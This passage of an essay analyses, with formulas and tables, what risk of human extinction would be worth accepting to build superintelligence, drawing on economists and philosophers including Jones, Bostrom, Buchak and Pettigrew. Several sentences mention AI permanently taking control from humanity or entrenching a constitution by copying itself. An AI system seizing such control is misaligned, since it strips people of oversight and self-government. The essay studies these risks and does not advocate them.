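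The single planner is another simplification. Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the companies building AI are racing one another and do not take full account of the risk they create for other people. They may also be less averse to risk. In his results for 10% growth without longer lives, an entrepreneur with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a 35% risk, while a more risk-averse person, with a γ of 3, would accept only 1.9%. If the entrepreneur decides, the other person faces a risk up to eighteen times greater than she would accept.

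### What would settle the curvature

As γ falls from 3 to just above 1, the risk worth taking for unlimited wealth rises from under 3% to over 93%. Growiec and Prettner say that most estimates put γ above 1, but they warn against relying on this too much. Their function uses γ to describe both how evenly people like to spread their consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. We may be able to infer the first from how people save but learn very little about the second.

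Evidence on how the value of a year of life changes as people get richer would be more useful. In Jones's function, when consumption doubles, the dollar value of a year of life is multiplied by about 2.2 if γ is 1, 4.3 if γ is 2, and 8.5 if γ is 3. If it only doubled, γ would be about 0.83 and utility would have no ceiling. The economist Philip Trammell uses evidence of this kind in *Utility Growth and the VSL* to estimate how much better life has become, combining the rise in the value of a statistical life since 1940 with the returns on safe government debt, which indicate how quickly an extra dollar has lost its value to savers.

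Such evidence could establish γ for the range of incomes people have had, but it would leave open whether there is a ceiling at levels of wealth nobody has experienced. The risks also differ greatly in size. A worker who wants $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not necessarily accept a coin flip for $5 million, although the price per unit of risk is the same. Choices about large risks would be better evidence, such as whether healthy people with good incomes would take a 10% chance of death and what they would want in return, though they would still be risking only their own lives.

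### Where the models reach a coin flip

In some versions of these models, the acceptable risk exceeds one half. In Jones's results, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a 57% risk in return for 10% growth and half the mortality. Growiec and Prettner's planner, with logarithmic utility, would accept a 53% risk for 40% growth if it discounted the future by 3% a year. If it discounted the future by only 1% a year, it would accept a 59% risk for 20% growth.

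When γ is 2 or 3, growth alone can't justify the coin flip, but very long lives can. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan and 10% growth, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of 50% for a γ of 2 and 48% for a γ of 3. Because the planner discounts each later year by 1%, even abolishing death would raise these figures only to 53% and 51%.

Jones also tries giving the future more weight. If lives don't get longer, this makes the planner more cautious, because more is at stake and ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. If mortality halves, it makes the planner accept more risk. In one of his examples, the weight on future years falls by 0.55% a year without AI and by only 0.05% with it, so the longer-lived future is worth about eleven times as much. The planner would then accept a 91% risk of extinction for unlimited wealth and half the mortality, even with a γ of 3. But Jones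 holds the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster when fewer people die, and much of the gain that justifies the 91% goes to people not yet born.

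## Counting future generations

Jones's planner accepted a 91% risk partly for the sake of people not yet born. But those people will live only if humanity survives, so counting them can also rule out much smaller risks. Whether counting them favors the gamble depends on humanity's chances of surviving without it, and on whether winning would make the distant future better or only bring good things sooner.

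### When the distant future is the same either way

Suppose that humanity, if it survives the coming dangers, will have a long future worth F, counting everyone who will ever live. Suppose too that F is the same whether people accept the gamble or refuse it. Accepting is then worth (1 − p)F. If s is the chance of surviving without the gamble, refusing is worth sF. F cancels out, so accepting is better only when

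s < 1 − p.

The break-even risk is 1 − s, however large F is. A 50% risk of extinction is worth taking only if humanity would otherwise have less than a 50% chance of survival.

That chance has to include later attempts to build the same technology. Suppose people refuse today and spend 30 years on safety research, with a 5% chance of dying out from some other cause in the meantime. They then build superintelligence at a 10% risk. Their chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, so today they should accept a risk of at most 14.5%. The coin flip would be the better choice only if the risk from other causes exceeded 44% over those 30 years, or if the research barely reduced the risk from AI.

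Longer lives, which account for Bostrom's 97%, hardly matter in this calculation. A century with eight billion people contains the same amount of life whether they live for 1,400 years or die at 73 and leave children to take their place. In their Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen asked Bankman-Fried why a utilitarian should spend a lot on extending lives if it costs little to get people to have more children. Bankman-Fried agreed, and said this was why he did not find life extension research very compelling.

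### How long a delay is worth

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than moving quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. Such a delay would therefore take away only a tiny part of the future we would lose to extinction. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

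If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk of extinction by only one in 100 million. Cutting a 50% risk to 20% would be worth a wait of up to 375 million years.

Bostrom also noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die of old age while they wait. His 2026 paper examines the question from that perspective, and he has warned that the impersonal analysis "might never get done".

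Waits of millions of years make sense only if humanity is safe in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, treats waiting as dangerous too. Let b be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and let c be the fraction by which safety research reduces the risk from AI each year. Waiting another year lowers the overall chance of survival by about b(1 − p), because something else might kill everyone first, and raises it by about cp, because the AI becomes safer. The best time to launch is when these are equal, which is when

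p = b / (b + c).

In Binder's example, the other dangers pose a total risk of 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, so humanity should wait until the AI risk is down to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that would take nearly four decades. Launching at 50% would be right only if the annual risk from other dangers were at least as large as the annual percentage fall in the AI risk.

The model also contains the best impersonal argument for accepting a coin flip. If the other dangers never fall below some fixed level, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so Binder concludes that it should launch superintelligence at some point, however dangerous that is. If safety research had stopped making progress and only superintelligence could end the other dangers, there would be no reason to wait.

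### If winning makes the future better

So far, F has been the same on both paths. Now suppose that winning the gamble would make humanity's whole future k times as valuable as it would be after a refusal. The break-even risk becomes

1 − s/k.

| Chance of surviving without the gamble | Future equally good | Future twice as good | Future 10 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 55% | 91% |
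| 70% | 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 95% |

If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving without the coin flip, taking it has the same expected value as refusing when winning would make the future 1.8 times as good. A utilitarian who refuses the flip when winning would make the future no better should therefore accept it when winning would make the future twice as good.

This possibility conflicts with Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They imagine a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also make the future 5% less valuable by restricting freedom and diversity. Maxipok favours creating this government, even though the expected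 value of the future would be 0.95 with it and 0.99 without it.

They divide the effect of any action into two parts. The first is the change in the chance of survival, multiplied by the value the future would have had anyway. The second is the change in the future's value, multiplied by the new chance of survival. If an action lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 50%, the first part is −0.4 and the second is 0.5 × (k − 1). Someone following Maxipok considers only the first part, so they refuse the gamble however large k is.

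In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects the future, if we survive, to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, refusing the gamble has an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. A coin flip between extinction and the best feasible future would have an expected value of 50%, and the gamble would break even at a 92% risk of extinction.

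MacAskill does not draw this conclusion. He uses the figures to argue that improving the future deserves about as much attention as preventing catastrophes. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add two percentage points of the best feasible value, while making the survivors' future as good as possible would add 72.

His 10% is also an estimate for worlds that have already avoided disaster, including a disaster caused by AI. Someone who wins the coin flip should presumably expect a future of about that quality, so the flip is worth 5%, which is less than the 8% from refusing. Defending the gamble would require a reason to think that AI built now would lead to a much better future than AI built later. MacAskill and Assadi suggest the reverse. They list postponing advanced AI among the ways to improve the future, because people would have longer to deliberate.

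The improvement would also have to last. If refusing the risk only delays the arrival of a world ten times better by a century, the winners gain one better century out of ten million, and k is barely above 1. MacAskill and Assadi think permanent differences are possible. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by making exact copies of itself and checking its goals against stored versions, and whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it forever. They think something like this is at least as likely to happen this century as human extinction.

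Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. If so, people who refuse the gamble would approach it too, and k would again be close to 1. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. This is a fair reason to doubt that all futures converge, but also to fear a hurried launch, since whoever controlled the AI could make a poor future permanent.

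### Double or nothing

If doubling value justifies taking a 49% risk of losing everything once, it seems to justify taking it again. Cowen put this bet to Bankman-Fried in January 2022, and the table continues it beyond ten rounds.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
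| 50 | 1 in 418 trillion | about 1,100 trillion | 2.69 |

Every round raises the expected value by another 2%, so a player who maximises it never has a reason to stop, even though playing forever makes losing everything certain.

The exchange later came up in court. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quoted a report that Judge Kaplan had described Bankman-Fried as "a man willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on Earth. Kaplan also made the simpler complaint that Bankman-Fried had no right to use the customer funds his trading firm was spending.

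Cowen compared his game to the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a casino that tosses a coin until it lands heads. The casino pays 2 ducats if heads first comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 ducat to the expected payout (½ × 2 for the first toss, ¼ × 4 for the second), because the prize doubles as its probability halves. The expected payout is therefore infinite, but hardly anyone would pay even 50 ducats to play. In both games, the expected value depends on increasingly large prizes that are increasingly unlikely.

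Bernoulli's solution was diminishing marginal utility. If every doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of utility, the game is worth only 4 ducats to someone with no other money. This doesn't help with Cowen's game if it doubles value itself, because value already includes any diminishing returns.

Some people who would take the bet reply that its critics underestimate what doubling the value of the world would involve. That value includes everything humanity might do in the future, so doubling the number of people alive today, or their happiness, may not come close to doubling it. A big enough prize for the first flip might be a world without ageing, hunger or serious suffering, and by the tenth flip nobody could describe the prize. Bankman-Fried raised a related worry when he asked whether the second Earth would be in a separate universe, because otherwise humanity might have settled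 it anyway.

This is a good explanation of why the bet sounds worse than the arithmetic suggests. It also implies that a real gamble can be defended on impersonal grounds only if the prize is worth as much as humanity's entire future. Cures and wealth for the next few generations would be worth far less.

Another response is to limit how good the whole world can be, whereas Jones's model limits how much one person can gain from consumption. If the baseline is worth more than half the maximum, a coin flip can't be justified, because even a perfect future would be less than twice as good. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, and say that intuitively no better future would be worth a 99.9% risk of extinction if that utopia were guaranteed. Suppose it is worth 60% of the maximum and humanity has a 90% chance of reaching it without the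 gamble. Refusing is then worth 54% of the maximum, while the coin flip is worth at most 50%.

MacAskill and Assadi object that the ceiling makes the right choice today depend on how happy people were in ancient societies, or on whether there are aliens. If the universe already contains an enormous number of happy aliens, nothing humans do can change the total by much, and over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line. Someone who believes in the ceiling should then act almost as if there were none, and accept Cowen's bet. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that there is any limit to how bad a future could be, which matters if some futures are worse than extinction.

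### What makes extinction bad

Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of future people is a loss. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so the deaths of the last 1% of people are no worse than those of any other 1%. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what the world would lack afterwards. Derek Parfit, for example, thought that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

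Bostrom's 97% fits an equivalence view, since it counts only the years of life that existing people stand to gain or lose. Counting the loss of future lives as well would lower it sharply. Torres reports an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people are still to come if humanity survives for another 10 million years with a constant population and lifespans of 100 years. Together they would live about 156,000 times as many years as the eight billion people alive today have left. If humanity were certain to survive without the gamble, adding those years would cut the break-even risk from 97% to about 0.02%. If its chance of surviving without the gamble were 90%, the break-even risk would be about 10%, even with 1,400-year lives for everyone alive today.

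Extinction would also cause losses that do not depend on how many people are still to come. Some philosophers regret that it would end art and science, leave a complete theory of the universe unfinished, or remove the only beings who can act for moral reasons. For someone who thinks such a loss is ten times as bad as losing all the years that people now alive have left, Bostrom's break-even risk falls only to 76%, but for someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad, the risk falls to 25%.

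Torres mostly favours the equivalence view but thinks there are very strong reasons to prevent extinction. The deaths of eight billion people would be horrific, and people who knew that everyone was about to die might feel a despair that other disasters do not cause. If the end were instant and painless, an equivalence theorist's verdict could depend on whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus thought it did not, so his followers might see nothing to fear in losing the gamble, but they would also have little reason to want the extra centuries.

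A third group, whom Torres calls pro-extinctionists, believe the world would be better without humans. Most of them oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. He has little reason to accept the gamble, since losing would kill everyone against their will and winning would prolong human existence.

People also disagree about whether the future would be empty if AI killed everyone. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the machines might build a flourishing civilisation of their own, in which case much of the value in Bostrom's 2003 argument would survive. If that civilisation were worth a fraction a of the human future, the break-even risk would be

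(1 − s) / (1 − a).

With s at 90%, the break-even risk is 10% if the machines' future is worth nothing, 20% if it is worth half as much as ours, and 50% if it is worth 80% as much.

Nobody knows what value *a* should have. The post's author thinks the machines' future could as easily be better than ours as worse, and that assuming it would be worse is a bias towards our own species. Commenters replied that the claim of comparable value needs evidence, and that machines with different values would probably create a universe that is worse by human standards. If the machines were not conscious, their civilisation might have no value. The author agrees that the death of everyone now alive would be a disaster in any case, and that delay would seem rational to anyone who thought such a disaster highly probable.

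## Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The calculations so far weight each outcome by its probability. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) argues that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them. Two people can agree on how likely and how good every outcome is and still reasonably disagree about whether to take a gamble, because one cares more about avoiding the worst outcome and the other about having a chance at the best.

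Her rule is called risk-weighted expected utility. When there are two possible outcomes, it is

value of the worse outcome + r(probability of the better outcome) × (difference between their values).

The function r turns a probability into a weight. If r(x) = x, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 50% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 25%, and the worse outcome gets the other 75%.

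With extinction at 0 and the baseline at 1, accepting the gamble is then worth (1 − p)²V, and the break-even risk is

1 − 1/√V.

A coin flip is worth taking only if V is above 4, instead of 2.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, tentatively suggests that a reasonable person can give the worse half of the possible outcomes at most about five times as much weight as the better half. At that limit, a coin-flip risk is acceptable only if V is above 6. Maximin, which gives all the weight to the worst outcome, goes well beyond this limit. The last column of the table uses r(x) = x^2.5, which is close to it.

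| Earlier estimate of the good future | V | Break-even risk, r(x) = x | r(x) = x² | r(x) = x^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth, γ of 2 | 1.05 | 5% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Jones: 10% growth, γ of 1 | 1.57 | 36% | 20% | 17% |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 1.8 | 44% | 25% | 21% |
| Jones: 10% growth and half the mortality, γ near 1 | 2.3 | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years, γ of 0.26 | 13.9 | 93% | 73% | 65% |
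| Bostrom: 1,400 years, every year equal | 35 | 97% | 83% | 76% |

The extra caution changes whether a coin-flip risk is acceptable in only one row, the one for growth and half the mortality. In the other rows, the benefit was either too small to justify the risk even without the extra caution, or large enough that even a very cautious person would accept it.

The same is true of Cowen's game of double or nothing. With r(x) = x², a 51% chance of doubling the Earth is worth 0.52 Earths, so a cautious player refuses the first round. But if each win multiplied the Earth by four, a round would be worth 1.04 Earths, and she would have the same reason as Bankman-Fried to keep playing until she lost everything.

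Buchak points out that attitudes to risk matter most when a gamble happens only once and its outcomes are far apart. A thousand coin flips that each pay $10 or nothing will average about $5 a flip, so nearly everyone should prefer them to a sure $4 each time. Humanity can't average out the extinction gamble, because it can't gamble again after losing.

### Caution and diminishing returns

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Many people would think it sensible for her to choose the 49. Giving the bad outcome a little extra weight can explain that choice, but diminishing returns can't, since the hundredth species pleases her as much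 as the first.

In the simple gamble, nobody could tell the two kinds of caution apart. Someone who uses r(x) = x² has the same break-even risk as a risk-neutral person who thinks the good future is worth only √V. Bostrom expects that most people would refuse a coin flip between death and twice their remaining lifespan. If so, the reason could be that they value later years less, or that they value every year equally but dislike the risk.

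Choices with more than two outcomes can separate them. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) gives a version of it. People tend to prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Someone who maximises expected utility can't have both preferences, because the first implies that an 11% chance of $1 million is worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million, and the second implies the reverse. With r(x) = x², the two preferences are consistent as long as $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much as $1 million.

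Applying the rule to extinction requires a V that measures how good the outcomes are. If V is measured in the standard way, by asking what risks a person would take, it already reflects that person's caution, and r would count the caution a second time.

### When refusing is risky too

A cautious person should also give extra weight to the bad outcomes of refusing. If s is again the chance of surviving without the gamble and r(x) = x², then refusing is worth s² and the break-even risk is 1 − s/√V.

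| Chance of surviving without the gamble | V needed for a coin flip, r(x) = x | V needed for a coin flip, r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

Giving bad outcomes extra weight makes less difference when the baseline is more dangerous. It makes no difference if the future would be equally good either way, because everyone should then prefer the option with the larger chance of reaching that future.

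### Choosing for people who have not said what they would risk

A developer or a government would be gambling mostly with other people's lives, and those people differ in how cautious they are. Buchak asks us to imagine an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave him in moderate pain if he has a spasm and mild pain if he has a pulled muscle. You might choose heat for yourself, but she thinks you should give him ice unless you know he would take the risk.

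She concludes from cases like this that when we choose for someone, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be.

Giving bad outcomes extra weight can change what a government should do. In Buchak's simplified climate example, letting industry grow freely gives future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of a life worth 500. Restricting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but lowers the value of the good outcome to 0. Free growth has the higher expected utility, −25 compared with −100. With r(x) = x^2.5, free growth is worth about −760 and restriction about −250, so the cautious default favours restriction.

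Buchak admits that she doesn't know why caution should be the default, when a daring person could complain that we had been too timid on his behalf. But she thinks this default matches how people behave. A carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts, even if they would all have preferred to leave on time.

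Buchak has since compared choosing for another person to dividing benefits among that person's possible future selves, where the worst-off self has the strongest claim. Buchak (2026) still defended such a link in a July talk. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, thinks the comparison needs more support, because it seems to justify caution on behalf of someone we know to be daring, whereas under Buchak's principle we should follow that person's wishes.

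Thoma sorts the possible views about choosing for someone else into three groups: we may apply any rational attitude to risk, we must apply one particular attitude, or we must defer to theirs. She finds no agreement among philosophers, and thinks much depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose a doctor can choose a treatment that will certainly cost a patient two years of life, or one with a 10% chance of costing her 18 years. The patient would prefer the first, but the doctor gives her the second, and she loses no years. If her caution was only a way of getting more years, she has lost nothing she wanted. If she also minded being exposed to the danger, the doctor has still deprived her of something she valued.

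Most people can probably imagine surviving a coin flip that could have ended humanity and still being furious with whoever took the risk. This suggests that they care about more than the result, although they may be angry because nobody asked them rather than because they would have rejected the odds.

Experimental evidence about how people choose for others is too mixed to show which attitude to risk is right. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) found that participants were on average more risk-averse when choosing for others than for themselves. But a 2020 meta-analysis that Thoma cites found that whether people were more or less cautious when choosing for others depended on the setting. It also found little relation between what people chose for others and what they thought those others would choose.

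If Buchak's default is correct, V must be above 6 to justify taking the coin flip for strangers. Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan gives a V above that unless later years count for much less than earlier ones. The estimates based mainly on economic growth are all far below 6.

### How caution can favour extinction

Pettigrew shows that the same caution, combined with a utilitarian view of value, can imply that we should end humanity. He imagines a donor who can keep her money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that raises the chance of a peaceful, painless extinction by the same amount. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

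| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people at a time live extremely happy lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Ten billion people at a time live in misery for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A small oligarchy might cause the misery by enslaving nearly everyone else. That outcome is as bad as the best future is good, but a hundred times less likely, so a risk-neutral donor supports the Happy Future Fund. Her gift adds about a billion years of extremely happy life in expectation.

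Now suppose she uses r(x) = x^1.5. This is less cautious than x², and Sheila would swap her even chance of 100 birds for about 35 certain ones. The one-in-100,000 chance of the best future gets a weight of about one in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises by half, to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future therefore gets nearly five times the weight of the best one. Since extinction would prevent both, the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

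Pettigrew then argues that even a daring donor should do the same. He describes eight roped climbers on a dangerous mountain, whose leader can't consult the others before deciding whether to go on. If she falls, they all fall. Five would continue and three would turn back, but he thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice might harm a group, we should combine its members' attitudes to risk and give the cautious ones extra weight. Since most people seem averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, the combined attitude may be cautious enough to favour extinction.

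His rule is milder than Buchak's. It lets a government build nuclear power stations when most people think the benefits outweigh the dangers, even if some reasonable people are too cautious to agree. It also takes account of evidence that falls short of knowledge, so a one-in-a-million chance that a friend is extremely cautious would not settle what we may do for him.

The conclusion in favour of extinction holds under many changes to the figures. With r(x) = x^1.5, it holds for any initial probability of extinction, and even if art, science and other achievements make the best future twice as valuable. It fails if they make that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, though for a slightly more cautious donor it fails only if the factor is more than eight. It is also easily overturned if both charities spend part of the money on making any surviving future happier.

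The result also depends heavily on the long happy future's tiny probability. Squaring a small probability, or raising it to the power 1.5, shrinks it enormously, whereas the weight of an equally small chance of disaster at most doubles or rises by half, respectively. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, happiness would still be a hundred times as likely as misery. But with r(x) = x^1.5 it would count for about 21 times as much, and the donor should try to prevent extinction. People who expect a successful gamble with AI to lead to a very good future usually give that future a far higher probability than one in 100,000.

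Pettigrew says he doesn't know what to conclude, and expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the utilitarian assumptions behind it.

### Whose caution counts

The second half of Pettigrew's argument requires a donor to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, see little reason to do this unless one is someone's legal proxy or elected representative. If a person's caution is only her own way of pursuing her goals, someone else can serve those goals in a different way. They also think a simpler principle explains why the lead climber should turn back, namely that people should not expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This principle explains why it is fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if he might be cautious, and why a doctor may carry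 out a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it. It also fits the extinction gamble, where the people at risk have not consented.

Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman deciding when to have a child. A child born in her turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child born in her thirties would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. The first child's caution would imply that she should have waited, while the second child's love of risk would imply that she should have had a child earlier. A rule telling her to adopt her child's attitude to risk therefore can't guide her, because it makes either choice wrong.

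Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires us to evaluate each person's prospects before adding up welfare across people. For example, two people might have a choice between a welfare of 5 each for certain and a coin toss that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Their total welfare is 10 without the toss and 11 with it, however the coin lands. If we add up first, as Pettigrew does, there is no risk to the total, so caution is irrelevant and we should toss the coin. But if both people use r(x) = x², the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, and both would refuse it. We would not be respecting their attitudes to risk if we forced it on them.

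In the extinction gamble, everyone lives or dies together, so the order makes no difference if people have the same V and the same attitude to risk. It does matter for the machine that kills half of humanity at random. Suppose V is 3. If we add up first, the machine produces a guaranteed average of 1.5, which is better than 1, while the coin flip is worth 0.75, so we have to accept the machine and refuse the coin flip. If we start with each person's prospects, both are worth 0.75 and we should refuse both. Mogensen's order therefore gives the more acceptable answer in this case.

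His order has a serious limit. A girl who might never be born has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she doesn't exist, so her prospects have no value to add up. In the published version of his paper (2024), Mogensen reports Pettigrew's reply that only our attitude to risk, not the choice we make with it, has to be justifiable to the people we affect. Mogensen answers that two people who both wanted us to leave the coin alone would find this a poor excuse for tossing it. He concludes that respect for others' attitudes may be largely irrelevant to the distant future.

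These difficulties weaken the case for being cautious on behalf of people who may never exist, but not on behalf of the eight billion people alive now, who would die.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Even if great caution is right, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that hastening extinction would be a good way to avoid a miserable future. People could instead work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war and poverty, which would also help those now alive. And since hardly anyone would agree to stop having children, causing extinction would probably involve something like war, extreme climate change or a rush towards advanced AI. Any of these might fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors much worse off. AI, for example, might permanently take control from humanity without destroying it.

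A lost gamble could therefore end in something worse than extinction. Suppose that the good future still has a 50% chance, but that 5 of the 50 percentage points for extinction go to a miserable future worth −10. With r(x) = x², accepting is worth

0.25V − (1 − 0.95²) × 10 = 0.25V − 0.975,

so it breaks even with a safe baseline when V is 7.9. Without the chance of misery, a V of 4 was enough. For a risk-neutral person, the same change raises the required V only from 2 to 3.

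If refusing is what risks the miserable future, caution favors accepting the gamble. Suppose that refusing carries a 95% chance of the ordinary future and a 5% chance of the miserable one, while accepting can lead only to the good future or extinction. Refusing is worth 0.45 to a risk-neutral person, but about −0.07 to someone who uses r(x) = x². Extinction is worth 0, so she would prefer even certain extinction to refusing, and would accept the gamble at any odds.

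For someone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome, extra caution always makes a coin flip harder to justify against a safe baseline. Someone who fears a miserable future more has to decide whether taking or refusing the gamble makes that future more likely. Some danger remains after refusing, since tyrannies can arise without superintelligence and somebody may build it later anyway. But a tyranny without advanced AI would depend on human soldiers and officials, and its rulers would eventually die. The immortal dictator MacAskill and Assadi describe would need the technology that the gamble would create.

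## Maximin and the rule never to stake everyone

Buchak's rule gives bad outcomes extra weight, but a large enough V can still justify the coin flip. Under maximin, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Accepting the gamble can end in extinction, worth 0, while refusing leads to the baseline, worth 1. So under maximin we should refuse however large V is, and the break-even risk is zero.

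In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing their society's basic rules without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or what they will believe. He argues that they should follow maximin, which means choosing the rules under which the worst position they might end up in is as good as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* quotes his remark that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He thought it made sense when we have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, when we care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options have outcomes we could not accept.

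### Do Rawls's conditions hold?

Estimates of the risk from AI run from almost nothing to 99.99%, and there is no track record to check them against, so Rawls's condition about probabilities seems to hold. But someone who is confident that the risk is 50% has a probability to work with, so the condition doesn't hold for her. Rawls came to think that this condition mattered little and that the other two were crucial. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise argues that an aversion to risk supports precaution better than an aversion to unknown probabilities.

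How much people care about gaining more depends on who they are and what the prize is. In Jones's model, with a γ of 2, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better for someone with an average American income, so she has little reason to stake everything for it. Bostrom's heart patient has strong reason to take such a risk, and Bostrom thinks ageing puts everyone in a similar position. Rawls wanted to guarantee people basic liberties and a decent income, but a person could have both and still badly want another thousand years of life.

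When the condition does hold, V is barely above 1, so a person who maximises expected utility will also refuse the coin flip. Maximin then changes the decision only for much smaller risks.

Most people clearly could not accept extinction. Rawls's own example was milder. He feared that a utilitarian society might permit serfdom or other serious losses of liberty if the benefits to everyone else were large enough. He also stressed that the people in his thought experiment choose once and can't renegotiate, which is equally true of a gamble that might kill everyone.

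Rawls gave an example in which maximin goes wrong. One option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. When n is 2, it may be reasonable to take the second option, which pays at least a half. When n is a million, the second option guarantees only a millionth, and it would be irrational to give up a chance of a million for that. Maximin favours the second option in both cases. Rawls replied that real societies don't face such extreme choices. The extinction gamble is less troubling for maximin, because people who refuse it keep their ordinary lives however large the prize is.

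### From caution to a prohibition

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to clarify the precautionary principle, the idea that we should guard against serious harm before scientists are certain it is coming. Governments had widely adopted the principle, but its meaning was unclear. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner proposed following maximin when Rawls's conditions hold and the feared outcome is realistic.

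Anyone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone accepts that the danger is realistic. On Gardiner's principle, she should refuse the gamble if she is reasonably content with the baseline. If she is desperate for what the good future offers, the principle doesn't apply, and she needs another way to decide.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the standard environmental cases. It argues that several practices from navigation match those intuitions better and can't be ranked from weak to strong. But a navigator can usually slow down or correct her course, which nobody can do after extinction.

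Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, proposed a rule that applies no matter how large the possible gain. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he wrote that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity may ever "be made a stake in the hazards of action". He thought that our power to change the world was growing while our ability to foresee the results was shrinking.

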